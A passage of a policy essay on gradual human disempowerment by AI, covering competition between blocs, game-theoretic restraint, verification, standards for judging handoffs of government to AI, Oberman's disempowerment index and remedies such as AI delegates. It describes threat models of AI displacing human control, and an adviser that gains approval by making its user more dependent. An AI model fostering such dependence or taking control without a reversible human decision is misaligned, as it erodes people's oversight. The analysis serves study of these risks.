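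He thinks the main disagreement is whether the disadvantage of caution ends or continues. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that two blocs start with equal wealth and that the reckless bloc's wealth grows by 20% a year.

| Cost to the cautious bloc | Its share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single loss of 10% of its wealth | 47% | 47% | 47% |
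| One percentage point of growth every year | 48% | 40% | 30% |
| Five percentage points of growth every year | 40% | 11% | 1% |

A one-time loss leaves the cautious bloc almost as important as its rival. A small yearly loss takes generations to do much damage, which might be enough time to reach an agreement. Only a large yearly loss produces the rapid displacement that the pessimistic argument describes.

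The size of the yearly cost would depend on what people are supposed to do. Suppose a firm runs ten AI workers that cost $1,000 a month each, under a human manager who earns $5,000 a month, so it spends 50% more than a rival with the same AI workers and no manager. If both firms grow to 1,000 AI workers and the managed firm still has one manager, it spends only 0.5% more. But if a law requires a manager for every ten AI workers, the managed firm's costs stay 50% higher however much it grows.

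Keeping a few people in ultimate control may therefore sacrifice very little competitiveness, while keeping many people involved may still sacrifice a lot. Greenblatt's argument is persuasive about keeping a few people in control, but it offers little to a plan that tries to keep institutions dependent on people, because once AI does a job better, an institution that still relies on a person has to accept worse results. He says the typical person shouldn't find his view reassuring. He also expects that groups might lose their power if they aren't ruthless enough or don't defer enough to their AI systems.

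Some competitive strategies may also be unavailable to people who care about human life. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses AI-enabled extortion and points out that a callous group can credibly threaten to destroy many human lives, including its own members', but a group that values those lives can't. A cautious group would have this disadvantage even if its AI were perfectly aligned, and technical progress could make it worse.

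### How many have to agree?

Davidson thinks the people in charge could avoid the competition by making a deal. Because governments can regulate their companies, the deal might only need the leaders of a few powerful states. Having so few parties would make it much more likely to last. If each party independently has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, an agreement between two parties has about a 36% chance of lasting ten years, while an agreement among twenty has the same chance of lasting one year.

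He also expects truthful AI systems to help these leaders bargain. Since the leaders would deal with each other repeatedly, they could punish each other for broken promises. He suggests that even in the worst case, leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI systems compete and then take control of whatever the systems have won, though this would do little for people outside the bunker.

When Davidson tried to make the best case for his opponents, he found several things that could prevent a deal. Leaders may hate each other's ideologies too much to accept terms that would benefit both sides. A very strong commitment might require them to put AI systems in charge of their armies, which many would refuse. And some groups might knowingly accept a slightly higher risk of disaster decades from now if it raised their status in the meantime.

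### A game between two blocs

A simple game illustrates when repeated dealings would be enough. In each round, two blocs each choose either to restrain themselves by keeping people in important roles or to delegate those roles to AI. The numbers are invented and represent how good each result is for a bloc's leaders.

| | Bloc B restrains itself | Bloc B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc A restrains itself** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
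| **Bloc A delegates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If the blocs play only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if neither did.

If the blocs keep playing, each can threaten to delegate forever once the other cheats. Let *d* be how much leaders value the next round relative to this one, so a *d* of 0.9 means they care about it 90% as much. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3 ÷ (1 − *d*). Cheating brings 4 once and then 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when *d* is 0.5 or higher.

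Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. If a bloc can hide its cheating for two rounds, it collects 4 twice before the other bloc retaliates. Restraint then requires *d*² to be at least 0.5, so *d* must be at least about 0.71.

| What happens after one bloc cheats | Lowest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| The other retaliates for ever from the next round | 0.50 |
| Cheating stays hidden for two rounds, then permanent retaliation | 0.71 |
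| Cheating stays hidden for ten rounds, then permanent retaliation | 0.93 |
| A 25% chance that the cheat secures 4 for ever, otherwise permanent retaliation from the next round | 0.67 |
| A chance of 50% or more that the cheat secures 4 for ever | Restraint never holds |

Suppose each round lasts a year, and a president cares only about her own time in office. If she has a 30% chance of losing power each year, her *d* is at most 0.7. She would keep an agreement if her rival could spot cheating within a year, but not if she could hide it for two.

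If a bloc that cheats first gets 4 in every round from then on, it does better than by cooperating for 3 a round, however patient its leaders are. So Davidson's hope for cooperation depends on whether a bloc that falls behind can catch up.

In ordinary economic competition, a country that falls behind can often catch up. If one country automated its banks and grew faster, the other could automate its own banks a few years later. A military lead is more dangerous because the leader could use it to prevent the other from ever catching up. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) imagines an arms race in which one side believes that AI and robotics have given it a large but temporary advantage, and is tempted to strike first. Plan A's provision for destroying new data centres is meant to prevent a permanent lead.

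Delegation also has to be reversible. With permanent retaliation, a single false alarm could end restraint forever. The blocs could instead agree to retaliate for two rounds and then return to restraint, which would work if *d* were at least about 0.62. But to return, both blocs would have to put people back into the roles they had given to AI. If those people had lost their skills, or the AI systems had become too useful to give up, neither bloc could do this even if both wanted to.

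The game also assumes that leaders prefer mutual restraint. A ruler who likes obedient soldiers and officials might value mutual delegation at 4 as well. No agreement with a foreign rival would help his people, because he isn't replacing them in order to compete.

### Attempts at coordination in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about the faster progress that would follow if AI systems did AI research. They warned that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of that progress.

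Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that AI may soon have to slow down, but that no laboratory can risk doing it alone. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument about society as a whole. However, the statement's signatories asked only for the ability to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) calls its wording careful and slightly vague.

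Fortune also gives examples of a government restraining its own companies. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. A single state can evidently impose short delays on competing companies. But a delay of a few weeks doesn't show whether a country could hold back for years while its rivals continued.

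The other two attempts came in September. At the White House, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and does not apply to foreign companies. After a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China about superintelligence.

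Washington's AI dialogue with China could matter more than the accord because China is the rival that American companies and officials worry about most. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification technology.

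The published aims of these attempts don't cover people's influence over the economy, culture or the state. The July signatories worry that AI systems will develop beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. The accord concerns how companies supervise themselves. A slower pace, like the pause in Plan A, wouldn't by itself stop employers and governments from giving more jobs and decisions to the AI systems they already had.

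An agreement about people's influence would also be harder to verify than one about AI research. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre or measure its electricity use, but they would struggle to tell a minister who thinks carefully about her AI system's advice from one who signs whatever it proposes. In the game, a country that could hide its delegation for ten rounds would break the agreement unless its leaders' *d* was at least 0.93.

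Even research agreements may become hard to verify. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asks how a US-China deal could last if both governments knew how to run superintelligence cheaply and could do so in secret.

### What central control would cost

Stronger enforcement could make cheating easier to detect, but it would create dangers of its own. Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI at OpenAI and Harvard, describes a trade-off between control and distribution, in which a measure that reduces one danger can increase another. Someone who fears terrorists or runaway AI might restrict powerful models to governments and trusted companies, while someone who fears concentrated power would want many people to have those models, and would want governments and AI companies to be more open about how they use the models.

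Verification is an example. He says it can be hard to distinguish research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable, and a company might disguise the training of a new model as the ordinary use of an old one. Inspectors would need extensive access to catch this, and he warns that extremely intrusive verification could itself concentrate power. The danger would be greater if inspectors had to check how ministers make decisions. An authority that could do this in every country might be the most powerful institution in the world, and it would have its own reasons to use AI instead of people.

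A pause could also lock in the current leaders. Barak compares it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched the position of the states that had already tested nuclear weapons. He accepts that the treaty was worthwhile despite this, but he thinks AI is different because it has so many peaceful uses.

A pause would not necessarily end the race either. If companies had to stop training new models but could keep selling existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. That could speed up the replacement of workers. Governments might also do as much research as the rules allowed.

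Barak also doubts that extra time would automatically help society adapt. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change, and he thinks they may treat AI more like climate change if its dangers are diffuse, gradual and politically contested. Gradual disempowerment fits that description well, so its critics can't assume that people would use a pause to prevent it.

He objects to treating a pause as a simple cure, but he still wants governments to keep a verified pause as an option, and he supports research into verification. He was also pleasantly surprised that Plan A combines a slowdown with open research and wide access to AI.

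Barak is more optimistic than Kulveit and colleagues about democracy. He argues that if AI causes widespread economic pain, voters will force the government to respond, so a country that remained democratic couldn't have a permanent underclass. His argument is plausible while governments still need voters' cooperation, but less convincing for the invented country, where elections continue yet each new minister faces the same foreign competition.

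But he recommends some measures that a country could take without waiting for its rivals. It could give legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens access to powerful AI systems that would help them scrutinize the government. An AI monitor could read far more than a human inspector, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards, so a government might trust it with secrets it wouldn't show a person. These measures may survive competition better than limits on automation, because giving a newspaper or a court a good AI system would barely slow a country's growth.

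## How could a plan's definition of success cover it?

Giving a court or a newspaper a good AI system might help people keep some influence, but a plan also has to say how much influence people can lose before the plan has failed. If every decision passed to AI counted as a failure, a plan would fail when a hospital let software read its X-rays, while counting only a takeover as failure would make the invented country a success.

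### Control, welfare or endorsement

A plan could judge the outcome by any of these standards:

- **Control:** people make the important decisions, or direct whoever makes them.
- **Welfare:** people live well, whoever decides.
- **Endorsement:** people who understood the arrangement would accept it, and they can still end it.

Three imaginary countries, all rich and peaceful, show how much the choice of definition matters. In one, voters watch AI systems run a few ministries for ten years and then choose to hand over the rest of the government. The AI administration is kind and competent. Voters decide every ten years whether to keep it, and some human officials stay in training so they can take over if voters reject it.

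Another country has the same administration with the same policies, but nobody chose it. One ministry after another bought software because it was cheaper than staff, until no human official was deciding anything. In the last country, everyone receives a large income, but nothing people say or do affects how they are governed.

| | Control | Welfare | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent AI administration that people chose | Fails | Passes | Passes, if voters really can end it |
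| The same administration, which nobody chose | Fails | Passes | Depends on what people would say and whether they can end it |
| Rich population that can change nothing | Fails | Passes | Fails |

All three countries fail the control standard, so it can't distinguish a handoff people want from one they would hate. All three pass the welfare standard, so a plan that adopted it would take no account of relative disempowerment. Endorsement is the most useful of these standards because its results differ between the countries, though it is also the hardest to apply.

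People in the country with the unchosen administration might be delighted if someone explained what had happened. But they probably couldn't end it, because nobody planned it and so nobody provided a way out. A deliberate handoff gives people a chance to set conditions. 80,000 Hours worries that an unintended handoff could replace people with AI systems that have no conscious experiences, or lead to fierce Darwinian competition between digital agents. Most people would want to rule out both before giving up control, but in an accidental handoff nobody would have an occasion to check.

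An administration that wrote most of what people read could manufacture their approval. Pollsters could reduce this problem by asking people before the handoff, and by giving them information from sources the administration doesn't control. Neither method would work well for people born 50 years after the handoff, who would have lived only under that administration.

Some people might choose to make their approval permanent. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asks what would stop religious believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful. Others might then copy them to prove their loyalty. Another reader expects few people to lock in their beliefs so completely, but suggests a worldwide rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up. The endorsement standard needs something like this rule, because people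 who can no longer change their minds can't withdraw their consent.

### Why handing over decisions could be right

Tom Davidson objects to treating a handoff of power to AI as bad in itself. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving big decisions to them with leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. He thinks aligned AI could be much better in every respect, and might even increase people's effective control by getting them more of the results they want. He concludes that refusing to hand over power to such systems could be a grave mistake.

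Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that much research since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical prediction has found that statistical prediction can outperform human judgement in some domains. Collins wants society to use these methods more, although he also finds gradual disempowerment a compelling threat.

Better predictions don't settle what people should aim for. A statistical model may predict better than a judge which prisoners will reoffend, but it can't show whether prison should mainly punish or reform people. A country could leave the prediction to AI and keep the choice of aims. The two aren't always easy to separate, though, since a forecast like the one the minister in the invented country receives can leave her little to decide.

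A simple calculation shows when keeping a way back to human government is worthwhile. Suppose a good AI administration scores 100, human government scores 60, and an AI administration that turns out badly scores 0. If people have a way back, they use it whenever the AI administration turns out badly.

| Chance that the AI administration is good | Keep human government | Hand over permanently | Hand over with a way back |
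|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 96 |
| 99% | 60 | 99 | 99.6 |

At 90%, Davidson is right that refusing would be a serious mistake, but the ability to reverse a handoff still adds six points. At 99% it adds less than one, which would not justify a large sacrifice. Someone who trusts AI alignment less should therefore be willing to give up more to keep a handoff reversible. The calculation somewhat overstates the value of reversibility because it assumes that people would notice a bad administration in time and could undo all the harm it had done.

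It also doesn't account for the harm people could do after taking power back. In Plan A, AI systems eventually get the final say over the most dangerous decisions because human governments can't be trusted to keep their agreements. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If an angry parliament could cancel the handover in an afternoon, AI systems would offer little protection against a nuclear war. A slower procedure, such as two votes three years apart, could keep the handover reversible while preventing a parliament from cancelling it on impulse.

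Reversal also requires people who can do the work. Suppose a country needs 25,000 benefits officers, and each trained officer can train four more in a year. If the country still has 1,000 officers doing the work, it can replace its AI system in two years, but with only 40 it needs four. A plan that calls a handoff reversible should specify how long reversal would take and how people would live in the meantime.

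### What could be measured?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators of human and AI influence over the economy, culture and the state. Some data exist for most of them, but every indicator could mislead.

| What to track | What data exist | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | None, since national accounts only divide income between labour and capital | Very cheap AI could do most of the work and still have a small share |
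| Major company decisions made by AI, and its unsupervised spending | Mostly private company records | A person who signs everything unread counts as a supervisor |
| Wealth in industries that use a lot of AI and in those that rely on people | Company accounts and share prices | It shows who profits, but not who decides |
| AI's share of popular content | Estimates from detection software | A human author may only have used AI to correct her spelling |
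| Relationships between people and AI | Surveys and companies' user figures | User numbers say little about how much anyone depends on the AI |
| How ideas and customs spread | Social media data, much of it private | A platform can change its software and alter the pattern overnight |
| The complexity of laws | Published statutes | A short law that leaves everything to an AI system looks simple |
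| AI's role in lawmaking, courts and security | Scattered purchasing records, with security often secret | A contract doesn't show whether officials follow the AI's advice |
| Whether democratic procedures still change outcomes | Comparisons of opinion polls with policy | People may get what they want without having caused it |

The first indicator could mislead badly. If AI did 90% of a country's accounting at a hundredth of the price humans charge, it would receive only about 8% of the money spent on accounting. Human accountants would still seem to dominate the profession, although they did only 10% of the work.

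The last indicator comes closest to measuring influence, but only if researchers look at conflicts. When voters and AI firms both want cheaper electricity and get it, nobody can tell whose wishes mattered. Researchers would learn more by counting how often voters win when the most powerful companies and ministries want something else, as in the dispute over land for housing.

If a plan used any of these indicators to define success, institutions would have a reason to improve their scores without giving people more influence. A bank rewarded for having humans make decisions could hire more people to sign loans. Practical tests would be harder to fake. For example, a ministry could switch off an AI system for a week without warning and see whether its staff could do the work. It could also give officials some cases without the AI's recommendation and check whether their decisions ever differed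 from it.

### A formula for individual disempowerment

The indicators describe whole societies, and none of them shows how much one person has lost. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes an index for one person and one AI adviser. The adviser can only talk, so it affects the world only when the person follows its advice. In slightly simplified notation, the index is:

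Dis(*t*) = V_alone(*x*₀) − E[V_beh(*t*)]

- *t* is the number of rounds of advice so far, and *x*₀ is the person's situation at the start.
- V_alone(*x*₀) is the most she could expect to achieve from that starting point without an adviser.
- V_beh(*t*) is what she can expect from round *t* onwards, given her situation by then and how much she relies on the adviser.
- E means the average over the different ways events could turn out.

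The index is the value of what she could have secured alone minus the value of what she can now expect while relying on the adviser, so a positive number means she has lost something. Both values are measured against the goals she had at the start, and later results count for less.

In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Alone, she always picks the hard one. Her reliance, ε, is the share of her choices that follow an adviser. If the adviser always recommends the easy task, she loses exactly ε per round.

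Now suppose ε starts at zero and each round of advice closes a tenth of the gap between her current reliance and complete reliance. The last three columns show her loss per round with different advisers.

| Rounds | Reliance (ε) | Value she can secure whatever the adviser recommends | Adviser always recommends the easy task | Adviser recommends each task half the time | Adviser always recommends the hard task |
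|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0 |

With the best adviser, the index stays at zero even though after 20 rounds she can secure only 0.12 for herself if the advice turns bad. Oberman shows that the index equals the damage already done to her situation plus the fall in what she can guarantee for herself, minus a credit for an adviser that treats her better than the worst it could.

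The total therefore resembles the welfare standard, while the fall in her guarantee resembles the control standard. Oberman connects the guarantee to the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, under which a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used. A plan that adopted the index should report the guarantee separately, because the total alone would not show what people had lost under a benevolent AI administration.

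The index is a theoretical proposal, and calculating it for a real person would require knowing her original goals and what she would have achieved without AI. Experimenters could estimate what people would achieve without AI by asking some users to go without an assistant for a month, but they would learn little about the effects over a lifetime.

Oberman's model leaves out changes in what a person wants, which are central to Kulveit and colleagues' worries about culture. It always compares the person with who she was at the start, although her unassisted skills may fade. It also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road. And its single number for reliance can't distinguish someone who follows medical advice but ignores political advice from someone who does the opposite.

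More importantly, the model contains only one person and her adviser. Under this model, as under Sharma and colleagues' definition, a voter in the invented country who never consults AI would not count as disempowered. Oberman says the results apply to individual relationships and leaves the question about civilisation to Kulveit and colleagues. The index could help a plan protect people from their own assistants, but it can't show whether the plan has protected them from an economy that doesn't need them.

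### What the proposed remedies would protect

Kulveit and colleagues propose several remedies, and a plan that relies on one should say what it expects the remedy to protect.

**Requiring humans to make some decisions** would protect their skills as well as their control. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes reserving some major government decisions for human deliberation, even if AI would decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate when they don't use it. A government could adopt this rule for its own decisions but would need other countries to join in before imposing it on companies that compete abroad.

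How much is lost by leaving decisions to people depends on how many they keep. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10% of patients and an AI system misdiagnoses 4%. If doctors diagnosed all of a hospital's 100,000 patients, there would be 6,000 more mistakes than if the AI system diagnosed them all. If doctors diagnosed one patient in 20 to stay in practice and the AI system diagnosed the rest, there would be only 300 more. Doctors could also diagnose first and have the AI system check their work, which would mostly just take more time, although doctors who expect to be corrected may take less care.

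**Taxes on AI income** would protect people's living standards but leave them dependent on whoever sets the tax. National governments would probably have to adopt such taxes together.

A constitution could make payments to citizens, such as a citizens' dividend, harder to cut by requiring a supermajority to change them. Sahoo proposes this rule for the budgets of institutions that try to prevent long-term dangers, so that governments couldn't cut them whenever there was a crisis. The rule could protect payments to citizens only while courts and officials still obeyed the constitution.

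**AI delegates** would represent people when they can't keep up, such as in negotiations between companies or hearings about a long and technical law. Davidson thinks many problems of government oversight could disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. A citizen could start using one before others do, but it would achieve little unless ministries and courts agreed to answer its questions and act on its objections.

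Delegates would also need a developer who couldn't quietly change their loyalties, and rules to stop a rich person from sending a thousand of them to a hearing. Delegates could also create the dependence Oberman describes. In Oberman's model, an adviser rewarded for its user's approval can gain by making her more reliant on it, if it gives enough weight to later approval. A delegate that regularly explained the issue and asked its user to decide for herself would help her keep the ability to dismiss it.

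**Stronger democratic procedures** would protect voters' ability to direct the state. Kulveit and colleagues want these procedures to be faster, more representative and harder to manipulate. Sahoo suggests permanent forums in which different regions, professions and generations discuss what they value. AI systems would organise the information but not replace the discussion. One country could do this alone and fairly cheaply. But a forum would help voters in the invented country only if their government could afford to act on the forum's conclusions.

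Sahoo doubts that procedures for challenging AI decisions would be enough, because people need expertise to use them and may have lost it by the time they need it. In his simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without such procedures and in 25 to 35 years with them. He chose the equations himself, so these figures are not a forecast, but they illustrate the reasonable point that a right to appeal is of little use when nobody understands the decision being appealed.

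**Research on aligning whole institutions** studies how companies, governments and cultures could keep serving people when AI does most of their work. It could eventually protect more than any of the other remedies, but it offers no protection yet. Universities and funders can start the research without anyone else's agreement, but governments would need to adopt its recommendations for them to take effect.

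One early idea, from Sahoo, is to put barriers between the economy, politics and culture by limiting flows of money between them, restricting companies' political speech and letting cultural institutions govern themselves. These barriers might block harmful influence, such as a bank's lobbying, but also helpful influence, such as public money for independent newspapers. Their designers would have to decide which kinds to let through.

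### Would the world of Plan A pass?

Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises Plan A's aim as slowing down superintelligence "so the world is ready when it comes". Whether the world in Plan A counts as ready depends on the standard used for readiness.

Americans would easily meet the welfare standard for as long as the citizens' dividend lasted. It is less clear whether people in other countries would. According to *Introducing Plan A*, countries other than the United States and China join the agreement as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. A plan would have to specify how large that share is and who could reduce it.

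These observers include about four-fifths of the world's people, so Plan A would have trouble passing the control standard even if Americans and Chinese kept all their influence. Alexander also expects AI systems with different values to settle their conflicts by "incomprehensible economic bargaining". People would choose their negotiators but couldn't follow the negotiation. To pass the standard, the plan would have to specify which results people could reject, and what would happen if they did.

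Plan A delays the handover until people trust the AI systems, but trust alone would not meet the endorsement standard, because people can trust a system and still not want it to govern them. Alexander says the AI systems could wait until 2100 to create superintelligence if they needed that long to be sure it was safe. People could use those decades to reconsider the arrangement, if they still had a way to reject it.

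One Plan A author is more relaxed about later decisions. In a reply under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the author says that by the time of the epilogue "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", which might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The author concedes that making them that good may be very difficult, and wishes the team had thought and written about it more carefully. People would most need a way to reverse the handoff if that work failed.

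| Fact the plan would have to specify | Example of an answer that could pass the endorsement standard |
|---|---|
| Who agrees to the handover | A majority of voters in each country, before it happens |
| What information they have | Advice from several AI systems that the government and its suppliers don't control |
| How people can end it | Two votes three years apart, which the AI systems must obey |
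| Who could take over | Enough trained people to run essential services within two years |
| How people would live meanwhile | A dividend that continues during the change |

The first answer would be hard to apply in China, which has no competitive national elections but whose government is one of the two that Plan A depends on most. The plan would need either another way for Chinese citizens to refuse or an acknowledgment that the world it describes fails the endorsement standard there.

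The promise that trained people will be available is easier to test. Before the handover, each country could run its essential services for a month without the AI systems it planned to put in charge. If hospitals and benefit offices couldn't cope, voters would learn that the handover couldn't be reversed, and they would still have time to postpone it.
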